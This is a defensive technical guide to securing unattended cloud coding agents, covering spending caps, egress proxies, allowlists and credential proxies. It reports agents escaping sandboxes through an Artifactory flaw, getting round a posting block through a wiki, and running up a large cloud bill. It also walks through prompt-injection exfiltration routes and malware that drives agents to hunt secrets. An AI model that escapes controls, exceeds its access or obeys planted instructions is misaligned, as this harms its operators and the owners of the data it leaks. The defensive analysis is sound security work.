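In 243 test runs, a session's total input reached as much as 14,293 times the input of its first call. Even so, the most expensive attack session cost only $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one, so an attacker would need many sessions, or one that nobody stops, to do serious harm.

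Limiting the length of each response doesn't stop a malicious tool from running up an agent's costs, because the costs build up across many responses. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such a tool to draw agents into long chains of calls, which raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task.

The extra work can also come from a skill file, the packaged instructions described earlier. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) had a language model rewrite 50 real skills so that they called for needless checks, retries and reports, and kept the most wasteful of about 20 versions for each task. Those versions used 5 to 10 times the normal number of tokens on average, depending on the agent and model, though a typical version would use fewer. In the worst case, a task used 76 times the normal number. The cost of one simple task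 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, so a developer who looked only at the results would have no reason to suspect anything.

Zhang and colleagues' defence is a check that the harness runs before every model call. It limits the size of the prompt, how fast the prompt grows, how many more tool calls the agent can make, and the total spent. The check stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed against it. In a separate live test, it blocked 10 attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish. They also tried reducing the history. When they deleted old tool results, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results, compared with 10 or 11 when they compressed the results instead.

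The makers of connected tools rarely provide limits on compute, time or money. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 randomly chosen tool projects and found that only 17 had any relevant safeguard and only one limited cost. The company running the agent therefore has to set the limit in its own harness or through its model provider.

### A worked budget

The benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used to compare harnesses gives a starting point for setting caps on the company's nightly job. Its 2,500 trials used about 2.2 billion tokens, 589 hours and 81,155 tool calls, an average of about 887,000 tokens, 14 minutes and 32 tool calls per trial. The true token average is slightly higher because the totals leave out some settings.

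Nearly all of those tokens were input, about 866,000 per trial compared with 21,000 of output. Zheng and Chen's August 2026 paper lists GPT-5.5's standard price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $4.33 and the output $0.64, or about $5 per trial. This is a rough estimate because the trials ran on a different model and much of the input would qualify for a discount.

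The cap has to leave room for normal variation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, when it repeated identical tasks, but cites earlier work in which identical runs differed by a factor of 30. Five times the average is a reasonable first setting, which gives a cap of $25, 70 minutes and 160 tool calls per session.

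The spending cap should be in dollars because the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. Five times the average is about 4.4 million tokens, which would cost about $133 instead of $25 in the extreme case where nearly all of them were output.

An average across settings can hide a very expensive one. With path limits on, the harness gptme used 602 million input tokens in 40 trials, more than a quarter of the benchmark's total input. That is 15 million per trial, or about $75. With path limits off, it used 4.5 million per trial and passed slightly more of the completion checks. The agent may have kept retrying actions that the limits blocked. A $25 cap would have stopped the average trial with path limits on, but it would also have stopped some trials that would eventually have done most of the work.

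A company can get a better estimate from its own jobs. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a single trial run costing 11 cents predicted what the same task would cost under other instructions and settings to within about 36%. Without that run, the typical error was 161%.

The cap of $25 applies to one session. If the company lets every new issue start a session, whoever files issues also decides how many sessions there are:

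| Sessions in one day | Cost at the average of $5 | Cost if every session reaches the $25 cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $5 | $25 |
| 60 | $300 | $1,500 |
| 300 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

An attacker with a script can file 300 issues in a night, and even if they were harmless, they would cost the company $1,500. GitHub's default of ignoring events from people without write access prevents this. A company that opts out of that default, or builds its own trigger as Cline did, needs two more caps, one on how many sessions can run at once or in a day and one on total spending.

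If all sessions share one spending cap, an outsider can stop the company's own work by opening a few issues. For example, if the company allows $100 a day for everything, four sessions that reach their caps use it up, and the nightly job doesn't run. Sessions that outsiders can start should therefore have a separate budget, so that only those sessions stop when it runs out.

Shared limits cause trouble even without an attacker. On 2 April 2026, a new feature under development at GitHub sent extra jobs to the system that runs Copilot's cloud agent. The system hit an internal rate limit and suspended all work for an hour. The incident affected about 40% of jobs over nearly five hours, according to GitHub's incident report (2026).

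A single company-wide alarm also works poorly because normal spending varies between jobs, so each job needs limits based on its own history. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents consume more than $7,000 of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). That is normal for them but would be 1,400 times the billing job's expected cost.

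### Harm that fits within the caps

Caps work against harm that grows with use, such as endless loops, fork bombs and unexpected bills. They only limit the loss from cryptocurrency mining. A miner in one session gets at most four processors for 70 minutes, which is worth very little, but a miner in 300 sessions gets up to 1,400 processor-hours. Limiting the number of sessions therefore matters more against mining than limiting the size of each machine.

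Hard caps on compute, time and money do almost nothing to prevent theft or deletion. A stolen key is a few dozen bytes, and deleting a database table can take a second, so any session with enough time and memory to run the tests has more than enough for both. Tightening the caps would stop the tests from running long before it prevented either.

Caps on the session also don't limit what the agent can buy elsewhere. In May 2026, an agent with access to an Amazon cloud account was asked to scan a small hobbyist network. It rented five servers with 48 processors each and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894 (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). Limiting the size of the agent's own machine wouldn't have reduced the bill. Only a limit on the cloud account,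 or withholding the account's key from the agent, would have prevented it. Session caps also don't help if somebody steals the key that pays for the model, because the thief's calls don't count towards any session's budget.

### When a cap stops honest work

A cap cuts off any run that exceeds it, whether the cause is an attack or a difficult task. Zheng and Chen tested a limit of twice the normal output on their poisoned skills. Token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times the normal amount. However, the agents completed only 48% to 68% of the tasks, compared with 80% to 92% without the limit. The test covered only poisoned runs, so it doesn't show how often the same limit would interrupt an ordinary run.

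Large builds are the most likely to hit a memory limit. Anthropic warns that its machines may stop tasks that need significantly more than 16 GB. On Cursor, the session ends with an unclear error and won't continue, according to the forum reply. A developer who finds the error in the morning may spend an hour looking for a bug in the code. Running the full build once under the same limits before scheduling the job would show whether it fits in memory.

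Time limits can cut off test suites. Claude Code's default settings limit a single command to 40 minutes, so a 45-minute suite can't finish in one command. The company can raise the limit or split the suite. Otherwise the agent may run only the quick tests, or end its work before the slow ones finish. The pull request should list which tests ran, and CI should run the whole suite again outside the session's limits.

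A deadline can end a session halfway through a change. If a new rounding rule affects four files and the session ends after the second, the other two still use the old rule. Committing after each working step limits the damage. It also helps if the harness warns the model at, say, 80% of the budget to start no new work and write down what remains. The hard cap stays in place in case the model keeps starting new work. A run that reaches the cap should be marked as unfinished, with no pull request that looks ready to merge.

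Clearer instructions reduce the number of runs that reach a cap. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. Spending an extra half-hour on the wording of a prompt that runs every night may save more than a tighter cap would, and it doesn't interrupt any work.

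## Limiting what the agent can reach on the network

Unlike caps on time and money, controlling *egress*, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, often prevents theft. If hostile text causes the billing agent to steal the code, the agent still has to send it somewhere the attacker can read it. Without such a route, the attacker may control the agent and still get nothing out. The agent also can't download more of the attacker's software or take live instructions from the attacker's server.

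A network rule applies to a connection regardless of what caused it, so it protects against hostile text, malicious packages and the agent's own mistakes. Network isolation stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

### Four levels of access

The strictest level is no network access. The agent can't send data out, but it also can't download anything, so every library and tool it needs has to be on the disk before the session starts. On Anthropic's service, package installs in the setup script also fail at this level.

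A looser design allows network access only during setup. This is the default for Codex cloud, where the setup script has full internet access and the agent then works offline, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Hostile text can't manipulate the model during setup because the model isn't running yet, but a malicious package's install script could send the private code on the machine to any server on the internet. Pinning package versions reduces this risk.

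An agent without network access can't open a library's online release notes. Codex's web search tool partly makes up for this. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

At the third level, the session may contact only the hosts on an allowlist. A proxy, which is a program that all of the session's traffic must pass through, enforces the list. The proxy should run outside the agent's machine, because an agent with root access could switch off a filter inside that machine.

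The loosest level is full access. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, which covers environments that companies create through its API, warns that an agent with full access can submit forms and change records on other people's sites, and that on some sites even fetching a page changes data. Anthropic blocks some unsafe hosts at this level but warns that the blocklist doesn't limit which other sites the agent reaches, and that "model behavior is not a security control". It recommends full access only for agents that must visit sites nobody can list in advance, and advises keeping secrets and sensitive files out of those environments.

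### One request through a proxy

Ghosh's Tracekit Box shows what a careful proxy does. Suppose the billing agent runs in Tracekit Box and tries to install a package from an allowlisted site, pypi.org, the main Python package registry.

1. **Leaving the machine.** The virtual machine has no network card, only a direct channel to the host. A small program inside passes the request along this channel to the proxy, giving the host name and port.
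2. **Name lookup.** The proxy finds the name on the allowlist and looks up its network address. Programs inside the machine can't look up names themselves.
3. **Address check.** The proxy refuses the request if the address is private, belongs to the host itself, or leads to a cloud provider's internal services. No allowlist entry can override this.
4. **Decision.** The proxy passes the request to the signer, a separate program that the agent can't reach. The signer applies its own policy and signs a record of the decision.
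5. **Connection.** The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without looking the name up again.
6. **Server-name check.** An encrypted connection opens with a message naming the site that the program wants. The proxy forwards the traffic only if that name matches the one in the original request.
7. **Log.** When the job ends, the company can export the signed records and check that nobody has altered them.

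For a host that isn't on the list, the signer must approve the connection first, and then a person has up to two minutes to approve it. The proxy looks up the host's name only after both approvals. In an unattended run nobody answers, so the connection fails after two minutes. A stricter setting suits these runs better because it refuses unlisted hosts immediately. However, it also makes the proxy decrypt traffic to every allowed site, which breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate.

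### Known ways around the filter

Name lookups (DNS) can carry data out even when a filter blocks the connection that would normally follow. To find an address, a computer passes the name along until the request reaches a server that the name's owner controls. If a program writes stolen data into the name, the owner receives it. Claw Times reports that the security firm Check Point found this weakness in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code, which blocked web requests but allowed name lookups. OpenAI fixed it in February 2026. The research agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS used the same kind of gap. The defence is to block lookups from the agent's machine and have the proxy look up only names it has already allowed.

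A filter that checks only domain names may also let through requests to dangerous addresses, because the owner of a name can point it at any address. That could be an address inside the company's network or that of the *cloud metadata service*, which gives a rented machine information about itself, often including temporary keys to the cloud account. Codex's optional proxy for local use blocks names that lead to private addresses, even if the names are on the allowlist.

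Copilot's default allowlist, published in GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, includes one such address, 168.63.129.16, and labels it an Azure metadata service. Ghosh's proxy always blocks that address. GitHub's machines may need it, but a company that copies the allowlist for its own proxy should leave it out.

The address can also change after the check. If the filter looks up a name, approves the address, and then lets the program look the name up again, the name's owner can return a different address the second time. This attack is called *DNS rebinding*. Connecting to the address that passed the check, as in the fifth step above, prevents it. Codex's local proxy makes only a best-effort check, and OpenAI recommends also enforcing limits at a lower layer of the network if hostile name servers are a concern.

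A fourth trick relies on sites that share servers. A program names an allowed site when it opens the encrypted connection, then requests a different site inside it. Comparing the server name with the original request catches some cases. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to catch the rest, and by default Tracekit Box does this only for hosts that receive one of the company's keys.

Some traffic may never reach the filter. According to GitHub, Copilot's firewall covers only the processes that the agent starts through its command tool, not connected tools or the setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. A company that relies on it should assume that every connected tool has unfiltered network access.

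### What Ghosh tested

On 26 October 2026, Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware. The four network checks confirmed that the virtual machine had no outside network connection, a request to an unlisted site failed, a Python package installed normally, and the proxy refused a request to the metadata service. Each check covered one typical case. Ghosh tested variants, such as unusual ways of writing a forbidden address, by feeding large numbers of malformed inputs to the code that handles them.

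That testing found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. In the most serious one, a malformed request could have sent a secret to the wrong site while the record showed only the permitted one. A company that writes its own proxy should expect similar flaws, and even a small one can defeat the whole design.

Ghosh's attacks were scripts, each aimed at a known way out. Ghosh didn't put a capable agent inside and tell it to escape, measure the proxy's speed, or run it on more than one host. Tracekit Box is therefore more useful as a guide to what a proxy should check than as evidence that this one would withstand a determined attacker.

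On many rented machines, the operator also has to add the host's public address to the proxy's blocked list by hand. The host can't detect that address, so the proxy doesn't block it automatically. Without the entry, a session allowed to reach the address could contact other services on the host.

### What the products allow by default

These defaults are current as of December 2026, except for Jules.

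| Service | Network while the agent works | What the setting doesn't restrict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex cloud | Off | The setup script, which has full internet access |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries and a long list of other domains | GitHub, connected tools, hosts for which the company has stored a key, and Anthropic itself |
| Claude managed environments | Limited or unrestricted, as set by the person who creates the environment | Files and repositories attached to the session |
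| Copilot cloud agent | A recommended list of package sources and related hosts | Connected tools and setup steps |
| Cursor cloud agents | Open | With a strict allowlist, Cursor's own services and code hosts |
| Jules | Open in 2025 tests | No filter described |

Claude managed environments are those that companies create through Anthropic's API. In limited mode with no other settings, their sandboxes can't reach any host. Whoever creates the environment should set the mode explicitly rather than rely on a default.

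Cursor's *Secrets & Network* acknowledges that open network access is risky because its cloud agents run every command without asking for approval and hostile text could make them upload code. A company using Cursor for an unattended job should restrict network access in the settings before the first run.

The evidence on Jules is older. In August 2025, Willison's *The Summer of Johann* described it as having "unrestricted outbound Internet connectivity". According to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Google received a report about this on 1 June 2025 and closed it 12 days later as something it was already tracking. Google's *Environment setup* covers the setup script and preinstalled tools but no network setting. Google may have added restrictions since, but a company should assume open access until its own test shows otherwise.

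Security also depends on who can loosen these settings. By default, GitHub lets each repository's administrators turn off the firewall or extend the allowlist, though the organization's owners can prevent both. On Cursor, a user's own choice overrides the team's default unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan locks it. Anthropic doesn't let administrators impose an allowlist on every environment. An owner can share a strict environment, but its restrictions apply to a job only if somebody selects that environment for it.

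### Why an allowlist is weaker than it looks

An allowlist specifies which hosts the agent may contact, but many hosts serve anyone who opens an account. Codex offers a ready-made allowlist called "Common dependencies" for companies that turn on internet access, and one of its 71 entries is azure.com. Anyone can rent a machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud and give it a name that ends in azure.com.

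Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes an attack demonstrated by security researcher Johann Rehberger. He planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Codex to investigate it. Codex downloaded and ran a remote-control program, which connected to a machine he had rented on Azure. He could then read the session's settings and files. He reported this to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day.

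PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, repeated the criticism in May 2026. Its *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* rates the list as high risk and states that Rehberger's attack still works. It adds that a popular list is an attractive target because many potential victims use it. Amazon's Kiro offers a preset with many of the same names, so an attacker may be able to prepare one attack for several products.

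The list is optional. Codex cloud keeps the agent offline unless somebody changes the setting, and OpenAI advises allowing only the domains and request types that a task needs. But the list's name makes it look like a safe choice for installing packages, and OpenAI has kept azure.com on it since Rehberger's report.

Claude Code's default list is active from the start and also has broad entries. It allows every address under amazonaws.com, googleapis.com and Cloudflare's r2.cloudflarestorage.com, all of which include storage that anyone can rent. Cursor warns its customers against allowing even Amazon storage in a single region, because a hijacked agent could then send data to any Amazon customer's storage there. Anthropic also routes traffic through a proxy that screens for malicious requests, which may stop some thefts. GitHub's entries are narrower. They name individual storage accounts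 and limit Google's storage service to particular folders, such as the one that holds Dart packages.

The same allowlist entry can cover different hosts in different products. In Copilot's firewall, a domain name also covers its subdomains, while in Claude managed environments it covers only that exact host unless the entry begins with an asterisk. Copying an allowlist from Claude to Copilot can therefore open access to far more hosts than intended.

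Even an allowlist entry for an exact domain may let the agent reach a site that accepts uploads. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives three examples: an agent can publish stolen data as a package on npm, post it to a public GitHub repository, or submit it through a Google form. The attacker can supply the account or key, so removing the company's keys from the machine doesn't prevent these uploads.

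Codex can limit the agent to request types meant for reading, which blocks most but not all uploads. A page's address can contain data, and a Google form can accept an answer that way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, some of OpenAI's agents that couldn't post found a wiki that accepts edits through ordinary page requests.

Other sites pass data along or display it. Go's public package service fetches code from whatever host is in the package name, so an agent can use it to contact a host that isn't on the list. The browser tool in Google's Antigravity allowed webhook.site by default, according to Willison's comments on an attack that PromptArmor discovered. That site records the requests it receives and shows them to whoever set up the page.

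### The connection that stays open

The agent stays connected to the model's provider even when its network access is turned off. The model runs on the provider's servers, so the harness has to send it file contents and command output throughout the session. Claude Code keeps its connection to Anthropic at every network access level. The services a user has connected also keep working, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. If the company has connected Slack, a hijacked agent with no other network access could still post the billing code there.

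GitHub also stays reachable, through a separate proxy that accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session. The agent can't use this proxy to copy the code into a stranger's repository, but it could still post the code in a comment on an attached one. Only people with access to a private repository could read a comment there, but if a public repository is attached to the same session, anyone could read a comment posted on it.

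Attackers can also send stolen data to an account with the model provider. PromptArmor reports an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which had access to Anthropic's own API. Hostile text led the agent to send files to the attacker's Anthropic account. A list of allowed hosts couldn't stop this, because the attacker and the victim used the same host. To block this route, a company needs a proxy that reads requests to the provider and rejects any that use an API key other than the company's own.

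### Building a minimal list for one repository

The best list for the billing job may be empty. To find out, the company can work through these steps:

1. Move every download into the setup script at a fixed version, including the tools that the tests need.
2. Block everything else and run a few old tasks whose correct results the team already knows. Docker's cloud sandboxes, described in Docker's *Network policy*, can start from a rule that denies all connections.
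3. Collect the hosts that the filter refused. Copilot adds the blocked address and the command responsible to the pull request. In Claude managed environments, the error message names the blocked host. Codex can export its proxy's decisions, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.
4. Find out which command needed each host. Leave out usage reporting, update checks and anything else the task can do without.
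5. Check whether a stranger could receive data at each remaining host, by renting an address under that name, uploading with their own account, or using the site to contact another one. If so, look for a narrower entry or another way to get the same files.
6. Enter exact host names, and add a folder path if the product supports it.
7. Test the result from inside a session. A listed host should work. An unlisted host, the metadata service and a direct name lookup should all fail. Repeat the test from the setup script and from each connected tool, since the filter may not cover them.

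The company should save the list in an environment that only this job uses, because entries added for another project would widen the list. The company should repeat the test when the project's dependencies change or the vendor updates a preset. Anthropic, for example, can change the package hosts that its managed environments allow.

If the billing project uses Python, the setup script probably needs two hosts, pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, which are the only ones in Tracekit Box's preset for Python packages. On Codex cloud, the setup script can reach both even if the agent has no network access. On Claude Code, the same list applies to the setup script and the agent, so the company would enter those two hosts and clear the "Allow package managers" box. Clearing the box removes the long default list, but the agent can still reach the two hosts all night.

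### Installed packages, a mirror or the live registry

A live registry is the most convenient source of packages because the agent can fetch whatever a fix turns out to need. However, hostile text or a simple mistake can also cause the agent to fetch a package that nobody chose. Some registries also accept uploads.

Installing everything beforehand removes both problems while the agent is working, but it also prevents the agent from adding a package partway through. Agents did this in nearly a third of the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, so some jobs will fail. This is acceptable for the billing job, because the agent can write in the pull request that the fix needs a new library, and a developer can decide in the morning whether to add it.

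An internal mirror is a company server that stores copies of packages. The agent can install new packages from it without contacting the public registry, and the company can hold back new releases until someone has checked them. A mirror gives much less protection if it fetches any package on request, because it then passes on whatever the public registry offers, and data can leak out in the package names it looks up. The company should fill the mirror in advance with approved packages and refuse uploads from agent sessions.

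The mirror can also give agents a route to the internet, as one did before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's test environments shared an internal Artifactory service, which let agents install packages without internet access. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI couldn't have patched a flaw that nobody had reported, but the models couldn't have reached the internet through a mirror that had no connection to it. A trusted job can copy new packages onto such a mirror from outside.

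Running a mirror this way takes regular work, so it makes sense for a company with many repositories whose agents often need new packages. For one nightly job with stable dependencies, installing them during setup is simpler and leaves the agent with one fewer server to attack.

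## Keeping credentials away from the agent

A stolen key can be sent out through the connections that stay open to the model's provider and GitHub, and it keeps working after the session's machine is gone. Credentials therefore belong where no program on the agent's machine can read them.

### What a thief could do with each key

The overnight billing run may come into contact with six kinds of credential, some of which nobody meant to give it:

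- **The repository token** lets the agent clone code and push changes. A thief could copy the private code and alter it. If the token carries a developer's full access, the thief gets every repository that developer can open.
- **Registry keys** either download or publish packages. A download key exposes the company's private packages. A publishing key is much more dangerous, because a thief can send malicious code to everyone who installs the package, as happened to Cline.
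- **Cloud keys** may allow a thief to read customer records, delete databases or rent servers at the company's expense.
- **The model API key** lets a thief run their own work on the company's bill.
- **CI secrets** are the keys that build and release jobs use. They normally stay off the agent's machine, but an agent that can change a CI file may get a job to hand them over.
- **Keys committed by mistake** could open anything. They arrive with the clone, and deleting the file doesn't remove them, because Git keeps old versions.

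### How often keys end up in code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of the internal repositories GitGuardian monitored, 32.2% contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, thinks developers take less care when they expect only colleagues to see the code.

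In 2025, 3.2% of the commits that developers made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, about twice the 1.5% average for all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, 2.4 times the rate for people working alone, but fell to 13 by December, about the same as theirs.

An annual average of 3.2% can't exceed a peak month of 3.1% if both figures count the same thing. The comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the extra leaks, because Claude Code's commits were about twice as long for much of the year and a person made the final commit each time. The December rate is the better guide to current agents, though it is a year old and doesn't cover runs where nobody reviews the code before the agent commits it.

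Configuration files that connect agents to outside tools are a newer source of leaks. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for such connections, and 2,117 of them worked. Many official setup guides show the key typed directly into the file, so a company should check a project's MCP files for secrets before it lets an agent clone the project.

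People often leave leaked keys active. GitGuardian retested keys that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

### The attack on Nx and what followed

In August 2025, attackers targeted Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about 6 million installs a week, and used one poorly protected repository token to steal thousands of secrets. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* explains that they got in through a CI job that inserted pull request titles into a command without sanitizing them, so an outsider could run code by putting it in a title.

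That job didn't have the key for publishing to npm, but its GitHub token could write to the repository. The attackers used the token to start the publishing job with their own script, which sent them the npm key. They then published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for four hours.

The malware in those versions collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It also looked for coding agents on the victim's computer and ran them with approval prompts switched off, asking them to list files that might hold secrets. It uploaded what it found to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the names of those repositories.

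Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attack on Nx exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 different secrets that worked. Most of the damage came from ordinary code that read keys from the usual places. The malware also asked coding agents on victims' machines to search for files to steal, but this added little, and the 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. About half the victims had an agent installed, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and many searches covered only Nx's own folder. Today's agents might search better or refuse more often, but malware can easily steal a key in an environment variable without an agent.

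Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories. The attackers used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

Nx then replaced its stored npm key with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived token from one particular CI job, and required a person to approve each release. Short-lived tokens can still be stolen. In May 2026, attackers targeting TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, took one from the memory of a CI machine and published 84 malicious versions in about six minutes, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321*.

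One of those versions reached the computer of an Nx contributor. Hsu reports in *Postmortem* that the malware used the contributor's GitHub token within 74 seconds, and that the attackers were still using it four days later. On 18 May they published a malicious version of Nx's editor extension in the contributor's name. The extension updated itself on a GitHub employee's machine and gave the attackers a way into GitHub, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Nx already required a second person to approve releases of its main tool, but not of the extension.

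### Secrets that exist only during setup

Some keys are needed only to prepare the machine. For example, if the billing project uses a private package, the setup script needs a registry key to download it, but the agent doesn't need that key afterwards.

Codex cloud has a setting that keeps secrets from the agent. As of April 2026, OpenAI encrypts them separately, gives them only to the setup script, and removes them from the environment before the agent starts. Hostile text that the agent reads later therefore can't make it print the secrets from its environment variables.

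Removing the variable doesn't remove copies of the key, though. A package manager may save the key in a settings file such as .npmrc, or the script may write it to a log, and the agent can read either one. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment also shares the container that Codex saves for later sessions, so a copy left there can expose the key in a colleague's session.

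Machines often hold several copies of the same secret. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were CI machines. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

A malicious package can also steal the key during setup, while the key is present and the network is open. To reduce that risk, the setup script can download packages with their install scripts switched off, delete the key and any file that contains it, and only then run the install scripts the project needs. The key should allow only downloads.

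It's also easy to enter a key in the wrong place. Codex has ordinary environment variables as well as secrets, and the ordinary ones stay available for the whole task.

In Claude Code, by contrast, the setup script runs before the session's environment variables exist, and Anthropic's proxy doesn't add keys to the script's requests. Any key the script needs would have to be written into the script, where anyone who uses the environment can read it. If packages come from a private registry with its own host, it is safer to install them after Claude Code has started, when the proxy can supply the key.

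### Credential proxies

A *credential proxy* is a service outside the sandbox that adds a key to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds the key. This suits keys the agent needs throughout the run.

In Tracekit Box, the agent gets a placeholder that starts with "tkbox_GH_" and ends in 32 meaningless characters. Its tools put the placeholder in a request to GitHub as if it were a real token. The proxy decrypts the request and checks that it is going to the right host, with the placeholder in the right header (a labelled line at the start of a request). It then swaps in the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it on. Malware that reads every variable and file on the machine finds only the placeholder, which GitHub would reject.

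To decrypt the traffic, the proxy has to present its own certificate, which the agent's machine has to trust. Ghosh made that certificate valid only for hosts that have a key, so the proxy can't use it to read traffic to any other host.

The real key could still get into the machine by other routes. A server might repeat it in a reply, so the proxy removes it from replies, including copies in several common encodings. The proxy might miss a copy in an encoding that Ghosh didn't anticipate. Tracekit Box also won't start if a project file contains the key. In Ghosh's tests on real hardware, the proxy inserted a secret for the correct host and blocked it in the wrong header.

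Claude Code uses this method for GitHub. Git inside the machine has a limited credential, which Anthropic's proxy checks and exchanges for the user's real token. A script that reads the GH_TOKEN variable finds only the words "proxy-injected". But a company can accidentally undo this protection by setting GH_TOKEN itself, because Claude Code then passes the real token into the machine, where any command can read it.

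For other services, Anthropic offers *network secrets*. The company enters a key and the hosts that should receive it, and the proxy adds the key after the request has left the machine. In September 2026, Team and Enterprise plans didn't have this feature, but by late November they did. Several details affect how safe it is:

- Listing a host for a key also opens network access to that host.
- An entry can cover every subdomain of a site. If strangers can rent one of those subdomains, the proxy would send them the key. Tracekit Box accepts only exact host names.
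- Every session in the environment can use the key, whoever started it. A key for the billing job should be in an environment that only the billing job uses.
- The proxy never adds these keys to requests to the main public package registries, so a private package on npm's public site needs another arrangement.
- Environments on a company's own machines don't have network secrets.

An ordinary environment variable is quicker to set up, but any code running in the session can read the credential stored in it, including the test suite and every package the tests load.

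The model API key is a special case because the harness needs it for every step. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* points out that a hijacked agent could leak the key it runs on, so the key has to be hidden from the program that uses it. Terok keeps this key and the repository key in a vault outside the container and inserts them into outgoing requests.

If a company builds its own proxy, some programs may bypass it. Anthropic's deployment guide gives the example of a built-in function in Node.js that ignores the usual proxy settings by default. If the machine has no other route to the network, those requests fail. The guide also suggests having the agent call a tool that runs outside its machine and makes the authenticated request for it. This takes more work for each service, but it avoids decrypting traffic and lets the company decide exactly which operations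 the tool offers.

### Short-lived tokens for one repository

A token that does enter the machine should grant as little access as possible and expire soon. For the billing job, a service outside the session could issue a token at the start of each run that works only for the billing repository. Each run is capped at 70 minutes, so the token need not last much longer than that.

Expiry works well when someone finds a key later in a log, a saved disk or an old commit. Most of the GitHub tokens still valid a day after the s1ngularity leak would have been useless by then if they had lasted only an hour. But an attacker who acts at once can use a key before it expires. The malware on the Nx contributor's machine needed 74 seconds, and the TanStack attackers needed six minutes. An attacker on the machine can also take each new token as it arrives.

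Limiting a token to one repository reduces the damage a thief can do, even if the thief uses it immediately. But a service that acts for a developer may start with access to everything that developer can open. Mistral's cloud agent uses such a token to clone and push code. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the token's access is limited by the developer's permissions or those granted to Mistral's GitHub app, whichever are narrower. A company using the agent therefore has to restrict at least one of the two to narrow the token's access.

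If the agent has its own account, the company can cut it off without locking out a developer, and can tell from its logs whether the agent or the developer took an action. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* describes this arrangement for Claude Tag, which works in team chat channels. Claude opens pull requests under its own name, and an administrator grants it access to repositories.

Terok creates a separate SSH key (a login key for Git) for each project, which limits the scope in a similar way. But an SSH key usually works until somebody removes it, so the company needs a reminder to remove it when the project ends.

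Even a token limited to one repository must allow everything the job requires. If the agent needs permission to push code, anyone who controls the agent can also push code.

### Misusing a key without stealing it

A credential proxy hides the real token from the agent, but a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in the currency library's release notes, and the billing agent follows them and adds a hidden flaw to the invoice code. The agent commits the change and runs an ordinary push. The proxy checks the session's credential and attaches the real token, so GitHub accepts the push as properly authenticated even though the attacker never saw the token.

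How much harm this can do depends on which repositories and branches the proxy allows. Anthropic's descriptions have changed:

| Anthropic's description | Repositories | Branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original announcement of Claude Code on the web | Not the focus | The proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch |
| September 2026 | Any repository that the connected GitHub account can see | No limit given |
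| Late November 2026 | API requests work only for repositories attached to the session | A push can update any branch, but can't delete one or create a tag |

A company that set up its agent from Anthropic's original announcement may be relying on a branch check that Anthropic doesn't promise in its current documentation. The hijacked billing agent could therefore push its flaw directly to the main branch unless the company's own GitHub branch protection stops it.

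Sessions now have narrower repository access than in September, when Anthropic warned that a session could open any repository the connected account could, even if nobody had installed Claude's GitHub app there. The proxy now limits sessions to attached repositories, and this limit also covers archive downloads. According to Anthropic's quickstart, a session can clone any public repository but needs the GitHub app to work in private ones. A useful test is to try, from inside a session, to clone a private repository that isn't attached and to push to a harmless second branch.

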